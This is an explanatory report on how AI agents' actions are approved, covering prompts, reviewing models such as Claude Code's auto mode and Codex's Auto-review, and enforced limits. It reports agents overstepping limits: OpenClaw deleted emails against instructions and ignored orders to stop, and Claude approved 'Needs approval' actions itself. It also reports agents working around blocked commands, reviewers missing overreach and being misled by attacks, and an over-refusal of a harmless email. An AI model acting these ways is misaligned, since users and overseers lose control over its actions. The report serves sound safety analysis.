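Purchases require stricter approval. The user reviews the items, sees the total, chooses a card and then approves with a security check such as a face or fingerprint scan. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be 'safe and easy to use'*, reports that each purchase requires this check. The prompt contains most of what a buyer needs to know, and the scan makes it difficult for anyone else to approve. These requirements may loosen, since Steele reports that OpenAI eventually wants agents to have more control over purchases.

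Watch mode paused the agent when the user was away, but a dot is supposed to keep working. Ortiz, who had asked for nothing beyond the initial setup, received notifications about things a dot had noticed. Since December 2026, an activity view has let users monitor, stop or redirect a dot's background tasks. A purchase presumably has to wait until the owner picks up the phone. That is safe, but an offer may expire in the meantime, and the owner may read the request on a small screen while busy with something else.

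### Approving a plan and checking work along the way

Approving a plan helps users catch a misunderstood goal early, but confirmation prompts are better for checking details that don't exist when the agent proposes the plan. Suppose an agent proposes to find a hotel near the station, book it and email the details to a colleague. If it has the wrong city in mind, the user can correct it before work starts, when it might otherwise spend 20 minutes searching there. The plan cannot include the final price or the text of the email, but a prompt before the agent books or sends can show them.

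A third option is to check the agent's work partway through. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) examines when such checks save the most time. The researchers first watched eight people supervise three agents, including ChatGPT Agent, on tasks such as travel planning and turning invoices into a spreadsheet. Seven of the eight disliked checking only at the end. Six said they were still unsure when to look, even though they could take control at any time.

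When something had gone wrong, participants usually followed the same sequence. They checked the result, searched the history from the beginning for the first error, told the agent how to fix it and waited while it redid the later steps. Zhou and colleagues turned this sequence into a model of the user's time. Suppose the user has verified everything up to step i and the next check comes after step j. The expected time to finish the task is then:

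T(i, j) = C(j) + P(i, j) · V(j) + Σₘ Q(m) · [D(m) + F(m) + R(m, j) + V(m − 1)]

C(j) is the time the check takes. P(i, j) is the probability that every step since the last check was correct, which is the product of those steps' success rates. V(j) is the expected time to finish from step j if all later checks are in the best places. The sum runs over each step m from i + 1 to j, and Q(m) is the probability that the first error occurs at step m. If it does, the user takes D(m) to find the error and F(m) to explain the fix, the agent takes R(m, j) to redo the work, and the task continues from the last correct step. A program works backwards from the end of the task to find the set of checks with the lowest total expected time.

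Frequent checks take time even when nothing is wrong, but they keep errors from building up. An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time completes ten steps without error only about 35% of the time. More accurate agents need fewer checks, but more checks are justified when steps are slow or expensive.

The researchers then tested the model's schedule with 48 people from a university community. Participants supervised simulated agents that filled shopping carts, edited images and played a cooking game, once with checks along the way and once with a check only at the end. The extra checks reduced the average time from about 265 to 229 seconds, or 13.5%. They saved about 29% when the error came early and about 2% when it came in the middle, but made the task 4.5% slower when it came late. Of the 48 participants, 39 preferred having the extra checks, and 77% disagreed that the checks disrupted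 the task.

This is good evidence against leaving all checks to the end of a long task, but weaker evidence for confirmation prompts. The participants did not compare the schedule with a prompt before each risky action, and nobody could lose real money. Sessions lasted about 15 minutes, too short to show how people respond after weeks of prompts. The model also covers only time and is based on the assumption that an agent can redo a faulty step. An agent cannot redo an email that has reached the wrong person, so the check has to come before such actions. Zhou and colleagues suggest that future work explore mandatory checks for high-stakes actions, regardless of how accurate the agent seems.

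### Whether prompts defeat the purpose of delegation

One objection to asking before each action is that people use agents to save themselves work, and an agent that keeps asking gives much of that work back to them. One participant in Zhou and colleagues' study would rather do a task alone than check every step. In *Trusted approval policy for repeated connector write actions*, a post on OpenAI's community forum, a user complained of having to approve the same low-risk edits to a project list every time.

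Frequent prompts can also make people less safe, because someone who turns them off has no protection from later actions. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) reports that default permissions in OpenAI's coding agent Codex required frequent approval, and that frustrated users switched to a mode in which the environment enforced no rules. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions within OpenAI, manual approval would have interrupted the user 720 times.

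Supporters of prompts can reply that this is an argument for fewer, better prompts. The forum user asked for approvals that covered one specific action, certain project lists or the next 30 minutes, not for an end to prompts. Mistral AI already lets users choose whether each function of a connected app needs approval. It suggests allowing frequent lookups without approval, requiring manual approval for deletions and reviewing these choices from time to time.

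However, the user should make such a rule deliberately. Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, because they may only reflect fatigue. A product that turned 20 quick approvals into a standing rule might make the user's least attentive decisions permanent.

Better timing also helps. An agent that has to update 30 records could show all the changes together, and one that is unsure which customer the user means could ask before drafting the email. But people may misjudge when they need a check. Many of Zhou and colleagues' participants considered the shopping task trivial and expected few interruptions, although the simulated agent was less accurate per step on that task than on the other two.

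The prompt could also be more specific. "Refund £34 to J. Patel, order 1182; you cannot undo this" gives the user details to check that "Allow this action?" does not. Salerno and colleagues recommend making it clearer what an action's consequences are and whether it can be reversed. They also want users to be able to reject a single action without rejecting the whole approach, so that an employee could refuse one badly worded email and still let the agent write to the customer.

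The details in an approval prompt have to be accurate. The most common error in Zhou and colleagues' first study was a mismatch between what the agent reported and what it did. In one case, the activity list gave 4 July as the start date of a trip while the screen showed 9 July. If a prompt repeated the agent's account in such a case, the user would be approving the wrong thing. Taking the date and price from the booking page or the payment service would be safer. Even then, they can change between the approval and the click, a problem that Chen and colleagues describe for agents that work through a screen. An approval should therefore cover a particular item at a particular price, and the agent should ask again if either changes.

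These improvements suit a person who delegates a few errands a day, and ChatGPT Wallet already uses some of them for purchases. They help much less when a company runs an agent hundreds of times a day, as HubSpot's customers can, because someone would still have to answer every request, even if each one was clearly worded.

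## The case for having a second model review actions

Another AI model could answer approval requests instead of a person. Supporters accept that people should decide hard cases, but they object to asking people about routine ones because it causes approval fatigue. A model doesn't tire, so it can check the last request of a long night as thoroughly as the first.

Separating the review of actions from the task itself may also help. The agent's main job is to complete the user's task, and Trębacz and colleagues argue that this creates pressure to treat an approval requirement as another obstacle. A reviewing model only has to decide whether a proposed action should run, and developers can test and improve that decision separately.

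Supporters also compare the reviewing model with actual users, who often don't check actions carefully. Anthropic reported that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode that skips permission prompts. It also reported that its reviewing model refused far more dangerous commands than people did in an experiment with 1,053 paid testers.

### Which actions auto mode reviews

Auto mode, Anthropic's version of this arrangement for Claude Code, lets many actions through without review. The agent can read and search files because reading and searching change nothing. It can also do whatever the user's standing rules allow, but auto mode suspends very broad rules, such as one that allows every Python command, because the agent could use them to run almost anything.

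Edits inside the project folder also skip review, apart from changes to certain protected files. Anthropic reasons that the user can inspect edits in the folder later with version control, software that keeps earlier versions of files. The reviewing model checks most other actions, including shell commands, web requests, actions in connected services and changes to files elsewhere on the computer.

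The review has two stages. In the first, the model answers only yes or no, without reasoning, and is instructed to block if in doubt. An action that passes can run immediately. If the model flags the action, it reads the same material again with instructions to reason carefully, and the second answer is final. Most actions pass the first stage, so auto mode rarely needs the second, which is slower and more expensive.

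The reviewing model has more than 20 default rules, covering actions that destroy or leak data, weaken security, rely on untrusted code or services, or bypass safeguards on shared systems. In one case at Anthropic, someone asked an agent to set up read-only access to billing information. The agent chose a role with full administrative control of the account, and auto mode blocked the action.

### How the reviewer judges consent

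The reviewing model reads the user's messages, most of the agent's tool calls and the user's file of project instructions. It does not see the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot persuade it that "the user implicitly approved it earlier". It does not see tool results either, so hostile text on a web page cannot reach it directly. A separate check scans those results and warns the agent about suspicious text.

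Anthropic tested other combinations of inputs. The reviewer was worse at recognising overreach when it could also read the agent's explanations and the tool results. It missed the fewest dangerous actions when it saw tool calls alone, but then it blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

Anthropic accepts that hiding the results from the reviewer makes some actions harder to judge. Suppose a user asks an agent to "cancel my job" on a shared computer, and the agent proposes to cancel job abc123. The reviewer cannot tell whether the agent found that ID in a search or made it up.

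The reviewer's instructions set a strict standard for consent. Anything the agent chooses on its own is unauthorised until the user says otherwise, and a question such as "can we fix this?" is not an order to fix it. According to Anthropic's current documentation, a user who wants to clear a block must name both the action and the detail that makes it dangerous. For example, "you can force-push" does not permit an agent to overwrite shared code history, because it doesn't name the branch. By the same standard, "sort out this complaint" would not authorise a refund, but "refund J. Patel £34 for order 1182" would. An approval normally covers only one action.

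Users can also forbid actions in conversation. If a user writes "wait until I review before deploying", the reviewer should block deployment until the user lifts that limit, even if the agent decides the condition has been met. But the reviewer finds the limit by rereading the conversation, so in a long session it may lose it, just as the agent can.

### When control returns to the user

After a block, the agent normally continues the task but is told to look for a safer method and not to work around the decision. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code goes back to asking the user to approve actions. Auto mode resumes once the user approves one. Users can also open a list of recently blocked actions and approve one for the agent to retry.

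If nobody is there to ask, the action does not run, but the agent keeps working. Anthropic's original design ended the run at that point. If the reviewer gives no answer, Claude Code treats this as a refusal.

The user gets control back when the reviewer has refused repeatedly, which may happen with easy cases too. If the reviewer wrongly allows a hard case, the user isn't told before the action runs. This differs somewhat from the division of labour that supporters describe, in which the model passes hard cases to a person.

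### The first published error rates

Anthropic published error rates when it introduced auto mode in March 2026. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless actions that the reviewer blocks, and the false-negative rate, or miss rate, is the share of dangerous actions that it allows.

Anthropic measured wrongful blocks on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees' agents. The first stage flagged 8.5% of them, and the second reduced this to 0.4%, or about 40 calls. Anthropic measured misses on 52 real cases of overreach, collected from sessions where an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards. The first stage alone missed 6.6% of these, but the full process missed 17%, or about nine.

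The second stage increases the miss rate because auto mode blocks an action only if both stages flag it. Its careful reasoning clears hundreds of harmless actions that the first stage flagged, but it also clears some that the first stage was right to flag.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model identified the danger but wrongly counted a related request as consent. For example, when a user asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes), the model accepted this as permission to force-push. In other cases, it treated one earlier approval as permission for similar actions. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewording the instructions, but the drawbacks of every version it tried outweighed the benefits.

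This weakness matters a lot because agents usually overreach while carrying out a genuine request. For example, an agent that deletes too many files has normally been asked to delete some. The reviewer can almost always find a sentence that seems to support the action, and a reviewer that reasons at length may have more chances to find one.

The 17% figure comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. The sample also contains only overreach that somebody noticed, and subtler cases may be harder for a model to catch too. Anthropic has since changed the default reviewer from Claude Sonnet 4.6 to Sonnet 5, so the current rate may be different.

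Suppose one action in every 1,000 is overreach. At these error rates, out of 10,000 actions, auto mode would stop about eight of the ten overreaching actions, let two through and block 40 harmless ones. Most blocks would be mistakes, even with a false-positive rate of 0.4%, and users who notice this might get used to overriding them. Still, without auto mode, a user who had turned off all prompts would have stopped none of the ten. Anthropic acknowledges that auto mode could be worse than manual review for a user who carefully reviews every action.

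### From an option to the default

On 24 March 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced the feature as a research preview for customers on its Team plan, who had to turn it on. The company still recommended using it in isolated environments and warned that the reviewer might allow risky actions if the user's intent was ambiguous or if it had too little information about the user's systems.

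Less than five months later, on 14 August, auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on individual and Team plans. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that it would become the default in most Claude apps on those plans the following week. Its current documentation also lists auto mode as the starting mode for Claude Code in the terminal and VS Code on every plan, although organisations with special settings for health data still start in manual mode.

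Anthropic strengthened the reviewer during this time. Claude Code now checks for unsaved work before running a command that could discard it, and reports the result to the reviewer. The reviewer also has more detailed rules about where confidential information may go. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested auto mode with deliberate attacks, and the miss rate on such attacks fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic made changes in response.

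There is less evidence for the October change than for the August one, because Anthropic says its published data cover only Claude Code. Users of other Claude apps might ask for help with a calendar or a customer's email rather than a code repository, and the data do not show how well the reviewer judges whether a message should be sent.

### How Codex's Auto-review compares

OpenAI released Auto-review for Codex in April 2026. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the agent works inside a sandbox, and the reviewing model considers only requests to go beyond it, such as reaching a blocked website or editing a file elsewhere. Turning on Auto-review changes only who answers these requests, not the sandbox's limits.

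| | Claude Code's auto mode | Codex's Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| What reaches the reviewer | Most actions other than reading, searching and editing within the project | Requests to cross the sandbox boundary, and some actions in connected apps |
| What the reviewer reads | User's messages, most tool calls and project instructions | User's messages, the agent's visible updates, relevant tool calls and their results |
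| Further checks | Claude Code looks for unsaved work before some deletions | The reviewer can look things up without changing anything, but rarely does |
| When it stops | After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, it asks the user | After three refusals in a row or 10 in the last 50 reviews, it ends the current turn |
| Who reviews by default | The model | The user, as of May 2026 |

The two companies disagree most about what the reviewer should read. OpenAI gives its reviewer the tool results, so it can check where a job number came from, but those results may contain hostile text. Neither company gives its reviewer the agent's private reasoning.

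Trębacz and colleagues' sample included 720 actions that would have interrupted the user if there had been no reviewer. The reviewer approved 713 of them and refused seven. After those refusals, the agent found a safer method in four cases and stopped to ask the user in the other three, so only three of the 720 actions led to an interruption.

Auto-review approved 99.1% of a sample of requests that users had approved themselves, so it rarely blocks what users would allow. This is weaker evidence of good judgement, because some of those users may have approved requests without reading them. The reviewer refused 90.3% of invented cases of overreach. Anthropic's result looks worse, but its test used different cases, which were real.

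Trębacz and colleagues do not consider Auto-review a guarantee of security. People and automated tests misled it, and it does not review harmful actions that the agent can take inside the sandbox. If the sandbox contains the only copy of a customer list, the agent could delete it without approval.

### What happens when requests are ambiguous

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes AmPermBench, a test of how reviewing models handle requests with unclear limits. The researchers wrote 128 requests for routine technical work, such as cancelling jobs or deleting old files. Each request makes the user's goal clear but leaves open which items the agent may touch or how risky the action is. The researchers compared 253 actions by Claude Code with a list of what each task permitted.

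Auto mode missed 81.0% of the actions that went too far, partly because it doesn't review edits inside the project, which made up 36.8% of all actions. For example, when the usual command for deleting files was unavailable, the agent often got the same result by editing the project's records directly. But auto mode also missed 70.3% of the excessive actions it did review, and it blocked 31.9% of the permitted ones.

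These figures are consistent with Anthropic's 17%, because the researchers deliberately chose ambiguous requests, which presumably make up a much smaller share of ordinary work. But Anthropic had warned about this kind of request at launch.

*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with newer versions of Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code, a coding agent from China's Qwen team. Claude Code's reviewer approved 54% of out-of-scope actions, Codex's approved 93% and Qwen Code's approved 80%. Codex and Qwen Code blocked a slightly larger share of permitted actions than of out-of-scope ones, though these differences could be due to chance.

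When the researchers looked for the cause, they found that 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions broke rules that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read. In one task, for example, a user asks the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of support tickets. The answer key allows it to delete only the user's own files, but the request never mentions ownership.

When the researchers added the missing rules and submitted the same actions again, the reviewers did much better:

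| Product | Out-of-scope actions approved, before and after | Permitted actions blocked, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% → 8% | 42% → 2% |
| Codex | 92% → 20–26% | 10% → 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% → 20% | 29% → 2% |

The agents also improved. When they repeated all the tasks with the rules included, they proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs. A clear request may therefore help more than a better reviewer. However, the added rules were a complete set taken from the answer key, and most users would forget a few.

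The reviewers had a rule that covered many of these actions. Auto mode's instructions class targets that the agent picks for itself as unauthorised, so a reviewer that followed them strictly would have blocked those actions and left the user to decide. Auto mode also encourages the agent to keep working without asking clarifying questions, which is convenient unless the request needs clarifying.

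### Shared blind spots

Critics worry that the agent and its reviewer will make the same mistake, particularly when both come from the same company. If both assume that "old files" means everybody's old files, the second model adds little. Supporters reply that the reviewer has a different job and reads different material, and that companies can use a stronger model as the reviewer. Trębacz and colleagues found that more powerful models were better at recognising risk and what the user intended.

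Yang and colleagues found no such benefit on ambiguous requests. With a stronger model, Codex's reviewer missed 82 of 84 out-of-scope actions instead of 77, and Qwen Code's missed 26 of 35 instead of 25. Claude Code's misses fell from ten to one out of 24, but only because the stronger model refused to carry out the second stage, which the product counts as a block. With that model, Claude Code also blocked 134 of 224 permitted actions in another test, up from 23. No model can reliably apply a rule that nobody has given it, but a user who knows that some of the files belong to a colleague might catch the mistake if they read the prompt.

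A model is also less consistent than the comparison with tired people suggests. Yang and colleagues gave Claude Code's reviewer the same 24 out-of-scope actions three times, and it missed 13, then 10, then 16.

A reviewer that knows the rules may also need to see tool results. If a command cancels a job by number, the reviewer needs an earlier search result to find out whose job it is. In a separate test with several models, reviewers that knew the rules but could not see tool results missed 60% of forbidden cancellations. Adding the results reduced this to 4%. Anthropic's decision to hide tool results therefore protects the reviewer from hostile text but makes it less accurate, at least for this type of task.

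Codex's reviewer sometimes had the opposite problem and approved actions that it had identified as not authorised by the user. It did this for 16 of 30 actions that it rated as medium risk, usually on the grounds that they were small or reversible. A user who had explicitly limited the agent to their own files would probably not accept that reasoning.

A command's wording may also hide what it does. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "make clean", which runs whatever clean-up steps a project defines. It removes temporary files in one project and deletes the source code in another. Anthropic tells its reviewer to consider an action's real effects, and the reviewer can examine a script that the agent has just written. But it would not normally see the contents of a script that was already in the project.

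Wu and colleagues' system runs each command in an isolated copy of the workspace, gives the reviewer a report of what changed, and restores the original if the reviewer objects. On tasks in which a tool concealed harmful behaviour, it reduced harmful outcomes to 7.8%, compared with at least 35.3% for six existing systems. It blocked only 1.0% of matching harmless tasks. Wu and colleagues designed both the system and the test. They also ran auto mode with an OpenAI model as its reviewer, so the comparison does not measure Anthropic's product. The method works only for effects that software can reverse, so a trial run of a refund would have to stop before the money moved.

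### Opacity and user choice

A confirmation prompt shows the user what the agent is about to do. With a reviewing model, approved actions go ahead without a prompt, and the explanation for a block may be brief. In most Claude Code sessions, it gives only the name of the rule that the action broke, such as "Data Exfiltration". A user whose report failed to upload may not be able to tell whether the problem was the file, the destination or the wording of the request.

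The companies respond mainly by publishing the rules. Claude Code can print its full lists of default rules, and OpenAI publishes the policy that Codex's reviewer follows. Codex also gives a reason for each refusal and by default keeps transcripts of the reviews on the user's computer. These measures help programmers who want to investigate but are less useful to people who have never opened a terminal, and Anthropic is now making auto mode the default for many such people.

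Critics also object that the maker, not the user, has decided who approves the agent's actions. Anthropic lets users return to manual mode with a keyboard shortcut or a setting, and it keeps any default they had already chosen. Users can also add rules that always block an action or always require a prompt, and administrators can turn auto mode off. These controls address much of the objection for people who know about them, but less of it for people who never chose a mode, especially if they assume that no prompts means nothing risky is happening.

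Users cannot override every refusal by asking. Auto mode will not approve sending secrets or code to an outside destination even if the user requests it, so the user must leave the mode or run the command themselves. Codex lets a user approve one retry of a refused action, but the reviewer checks the request again and can still refuse. Both limits resemble Operator's refusal to transfer money. They restrict the user's authority, but they also prevent a single careless instruction from releasing a company's passwords.

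Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI tools, accepted in August 2026 that auto mode is better than constant prompts but wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's results. He would rather give agents no access to data or tools that could do serious harm, so that less depends on whether a person or a model makes the right decision. Anthropic still advises people to personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

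## The case for limits set in advance and enforced by software

Willison prefers to keep dangerous tools away from agents, which reflects a wider view that safety should not depend on a user or a reviewing model making the right decision at the last moment. A model usually follows its instructions, but it may lose them during a long task, misread them or follow hostile text instead. A limit enforced by the surrounding software applies whatever the model decides. For example, if an agent's email connection has no permission to delete messages, the agent cannot delete them through that connection.

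Limits set in advance and enforced by software work even when nobody is available to answer a permission prompt, and they need little attention once set. People can also inspect them beforehand. An employer can read a list of five permitted websites and know where an agent may go, but there is no comparable way to tell from a model which requests it will refuse.

### The OpenClaw inbox incident

In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, was running an open-source agent called OpenClaw on her own computer. She asked it to look through her email and suggest what to archive or delete. Her request included the words "don't action until I tell you to", according to TechBriefly's *OpenClaw AI agent ignores instructions wipes 200 emails for Meta director* (2026). OpenClaw had worked well on a test inbox for weeks, but on her main inbox it deleted more than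 200 emails.

Krebs on Security (2026) reported that Yue posted screenshots in which she repeatedly ordered the agent to stop. She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer. IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* quotes her telling the agent that it stopped only when she "killed all the processes on the host".

Yue called this a "rookie mistake". Ahmed (2026), in *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’*, explains that her real inbox was too large for the instruction that had worked in the test, and mentions "compaction effects", meaning the summarising of older messages during long tasks. The summary apparently left out the instruction to wait. The small test inbox never filled the context window, so it could not reveal this problem.

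Like the instruction to wait, the order to stop was text that the model could fail to follow. The agent's apology, with its promise that "It won't happen again," had the same weakness. Only ending the program worked, because that did not depend on the model following an instruction.

This is one case, known mainly from Yue's own posts, so we can't infer from it how often agents ignore such instructions. But no attacker was involved, and Yue works in AI safety. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) cites the case as evidence that an instruction in ordinary language is not necessarily an enforced boundary.

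OpenClaw's security documentation makes the same distinction. It describes the system prompt, which gives a model its general instructions, as "soft guidance only". Hard enforcement comes from tool restrictions, command approvals, sandboxes and lists of who may contact the agent. However, as of May 2026, OpenClaw ran commands on the user's computer without approval prompts by default, which it described as a deliberate choice for trusted personal use. The sandbox was also off by default, so these limits protected only users who knew they needed them.

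Better models may weaken the argument for hard limits. A later OpenClaw page, *Prompt injection*, treats the choice of model as a meaningful protection. It cites a contest with 272,000 attacks in which 0.5% succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. But an attack counted as successful only if the agent carried out the harmful action and hid it from the user. Attackers who adapted to a particular defence have also succeeded more than 80% of the time. OpenClaw still recommends hard enforcement wherever the possible damage would be unacceptable.

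### How enforced limits work

A sandbox limits what an agent can do even when the agent runs a harmful command. NVIDIA's NemoClaw, for example, runs OpenClaw in a sandbox with a policy file that controls access to files and the network. According to NVIDIA's *Which Open-Source Stack Adds Policy-Based Security Guardrails to an OpenClaw Assistant?* (2026), the software intercepts requests to any host that is not on its list, and an operator can approve other hosts. If a hidden instruction told the agent to upload a customer list to an unknown website, the software would stop the request. But the default list includes the messaging service Telegram, so an agent with a Telegram account could perhaps send the customer list that way. NVIDIA leaves security inside the application, including detecting prompt injection, to OpenClaw.

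Narrow account access limits what the agent can do within a service. Anthropic's guide to connectors, which link Claude to outside services, includes the example of an organisation that lets Claude search and summarise email but not send it. Employees cannot override this setting. A connector also normally has no more access than the person using it, so an employee who cannot open a payroll file cannot get Claude to open it either.

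Access can start out broad, so users should check what they have granted. Hartherz notes in *Claude*, a short guide for developers, that connecting a service in Claude Code gives it full permissions, and explains how to block the tools that write or delete. Blocking them in Claude does not necessarily reduce the access the service itself has granted. Similarly, OpenAI says that changing an app's permissions in ChatGPT does not revoke the provider's authorisation, so a user who wants to end access has to disconnect the account. A separate read-only account would be safer still, because its limits would apply even if the agent's own settings failed.

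According to Anthropic, a standing rule that blocks an action in Claude Code applies in every mode, including the one that skips permission prompts. A team could therefore block the command that publishes its website and still let the agent edit the pages. The rule has to cover every form of the action, because agents look for other routes, as Claude Code did in the tests by Ji and colleagues. OpenClaw warns that one of its block lists matches only exact command names and does not inspect the text of a shell command.

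A spending limit requires software that checks the amount. Yan built a system in which users choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for everyday consequences such as spending money or deleting something. It classifies each tool by what the tool can do, not by the details of each request, so it would treat a £5 refund and a £500 refund the same way. According to Yan, another research system, Progent, also applies rules to a tool's inputs. With such rules, a shop could allow refunds of up to £50 and require approval for larger ones. It would also need a daily limit on total refunds, because a faulty agent could otherwise issue 200 refunds of £49.

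Information flow control restricts where private data can go. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, describe systems that attach security labels to data and tools. Private data can go only to private tools, while public data can go to either kind. For example, the refund agent could pass a customer's home address to the shop's private order system but not post it on a public review site. Because software checks the labels, a hidden instruction to post the address would fail even if the model tried to follow it. Labelling everything correctly is difficult, however. Michael and Roesner found that users could often label their own request, but not the outside data and tools.

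### What 21 research proposals offer

Michael and Roesner studied permissions that individual users can set, rather than one policy for all of a product's users. They started with 30 papers and systems and removed nine that did not fit, such as those covering only models without tools. The remaining 21 date from 2024 to 2026 and include 12 preprints. The researchers classified each by how users specify limits, how the system derives its internal rules from them, and how it enforces those rules.

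| Stage | What it involves | What the proposals do |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | The user states what the agent may do | Plain language in six, fixed choices in five, security labels in three, structured rules in two, program code in one; five give the user no way to state limits |
| Derivation | The system turns this into an internal rule | Nine can use the user's rule exactly as stated; in seven AI can predict the rule from the task or context, in four AI can translate what the user wrote, and two translate it without AI |
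| Enforcement | Something detects or stops a violation | Twelve use software without AI, three of which also ask the user; the rest mostly rely on an AI reviewer or AI-written checks |

Some proposals appear more than once in a row because they offer several methods. Plain language is the easiest method for users, but it leaves more to interpret. If someone writes "don't share anything personal with shops", a model may have to decide whether a delivery address counts as personal. Once the model has produced a precise rule, ordinary software can apply it consistently, even if the model misunderstood the instruction.

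Three aims recurred in the proposals. Twelve tried to reduce the work of setting permissions, 11 based their rules on formal methods such as typed languages or logic, and 12 enforced rules deterministically, without relying on an AI model's judgement. Michael and Roesner conclude that no proposal fully achieved all three. But their lists include one system, FORGE, under all three aims, so the gap may be smaller than they suggest.

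Other gaps seem more serious. None of the proposals had a formal proof that its enforcement code worked correctly. Only six clearly allowed users to change or revoke a permission later, and two of those allowed it only between sessions. A user who gave an agent access to a folder by mistake might therefore have to end a long task to revoke that access. Six proposals did not specify which threats they were meant to stop, and only one, GAAP, treated the agent's provider as a possible threat to the user's privacy.

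### What five commercial agents offered

Michael and Roesner then tested five products from two companies in late May and early June 2026: the Claude chatbot, Claude Cowork, ChatGPT's chat mode, ChatGPT's agent mode and Codex. They set up each product in a clean environment and, where they could, granted it a few permissions, such as access to a Gmail account made for the study. They gave it tasks such as drafting and sending an email, repeated the tasks under each available setting, and checked whether revoking access worked.

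The researchers found that these products pushed users towards one of two extremes, either answering frequent prompts or letting a model make decisions that they could not easily see or control. In ChatGPT's chat mode, every action with a permission policy required approval, and they found no way to give approval in advance. Codex also asked for approval by default. Its clearly labelled setting for automatic review covered every tool in the session, so a user could not have a model review file edits and still approve emails personally.

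Users could not set permissions for the remote browser in ChatGPT's agent mode. The agent opened Gmail there without asking, although ChatGPT needed permission to use Gmail as a connected app. A user might still have seen the confirmation prompts that OpenAI had trained the agent to show, but could not make the agent ask before opening the mailbox.

The Claude chatbot let users set each tool to "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked". With "Needs approval" selected, Claude sometimes approved an action itself without telling the user. In one case it created an email draft, and the browser's technical log listed the request as not requiring approval. Michael and Roesner reproduced this behaviour on at least three occasions in June and July, and reported it to Anthropic on 2 July. Users could prevent it only by revoking access to the tool.

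An unwanted draft does little harm, and Michael and Roesner do not report that Claude sent an email this way. The "Needs approval" label is more worrying, because a user who selects it will reasonably expect to give the approval. When the researchers asked, Claude answered that it had inferred permission from their request. That may be true, but a model's account of its own behaviour is weak evidence of what the software did.

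Once a user had let Claude Cowork delete files in a folder, they could not withdraw that permission within the app. New sessions started without the permission, but old sessions still had it when the user reopened them. ChatGPT sometimes applied stricter limits than the user had chosen. For example, it refused to send a harmless email because the text looked like a prompt injection.

These tests are good evidence that certain behaviours occurred, but they do not show how often they occur. The tests covered only a few tasks, the researchers could not inspect how the products worked internally, and the companies have since changed some of the products.

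### What has changed since the tests

ChatGPT's chat mode has changed the most. By about late August 2026, OpenAI offered the range of permission settings described earlier, so users can approve some actions in advance. Michael and Roesner could not do this, and *Trusted approval policy for repeated connector write actions* had requested it. OpenAI still decides which actions count as low-risk.

ChatGPT Work's cloud browser has replaced the agent mode they tested. Its website prompts let users control which sites the agent visits, but the agent still has to recognise which actions on a site are consequential.

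Anthropic's current guide to Claude's connectors refers users to a way to make Claude ask before each use of a specific tool, in both chat and Cowork. This suggests that users can now require a prompt, which they could not do in June. However, the "Needs approval" label apparently still does not guarantee one. According to *2.2 Modes and Governance* (2026), from a training workshop for the company Grupo Salinas, when a tool has this label, Claude asks the user in manual mode, decides for itself in auto mode, and goes ahead in the mode that skips approvals. Hartherz likewise notes that the label amounts to permission in auto mode.

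The behaviour Michael and Roesner found in the summer may therefore now be normal in auto mode. "Blocked" is more dependable because it applies in all three modes. Claude's browser extension also has some protections that apply in every mode, such as Anthropic's requirement of explicit permission for permanent deletions, including of emails. That requirement would have covered Yue's case, provided that ordinary software enforces it. If it is an instruction to the model, it has the same weakness as her instruction.

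### Google's layers in Chrome

Google's design for agents in Chrome combines hard limits with models and prompts. In *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, Parker (2025) assumes that the main model is vulnerable to prompt injection because it has to read web pages. Other layers are therefore meant to limit what the model can do if an injection succeeds.

One layer restricts the agent to certain origins (roughly, websites). For each task, Chrome is designed to keep one list of origins the agent may only read and another of origins where it may also click and type. If a user asks the agent to buy the ingredients for a recipe, the recipe site could be on the first list and the supermarket's site on the second. The browser can withhold content from any other origin, such as an advertisement embedded in the recipe page, so it never reaches the model.

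This would stop the attack in OpenAI's restaurant example, because the user's mailbox has nothing to do with finding a restaurant and should not be on either list. But if the user also asked the agent to email the booking to a friend, the mailbox would be on the list and this layer alone would no longer block the attack.

In Chrome, a gating function decides which origins are relevant to a task. When the agent tries to visit a new origin, a model makes this decision without seeing any web content, so a page cannot directly influence it. The limit still depends partly on a model's judgement, but a model that has read a malicious page cannot change it. Chrome also restricts web addresses written by the model to known public ones, because an address can carry private information to an attacker.

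A separate Gemini model, the User Alignment Critic, then checks whether each proposed action serves the user's goal. It receives only a description of the action, not the page. If it rejects the action, the main model must revise its plan, and after repeated rejections the main model can return control to the user. Anthropic also shields its reviewing model from hostile text, and Google's critic probably has a similar weakness. For example, it might not detect that a button labelled "Continue" places an order. Parker acknowledges that the critic has less context but argues that its task is simpler.

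Finally, Chrome requires the user's confirmation before the agent opens any site on a fixed list of sensitive ones, such as banks and medical services. It also asks before the agent signs in with a saved password, which the model never sees. Purchases and messages have weaker protection, since Parker writes only that the agent "will try to pause" before them. Ordinary software can recognise a bank's address, but recognising every button that spends money is harder. The user can also follow a log of the agent's steps, and can stop the agent or take over at any time.

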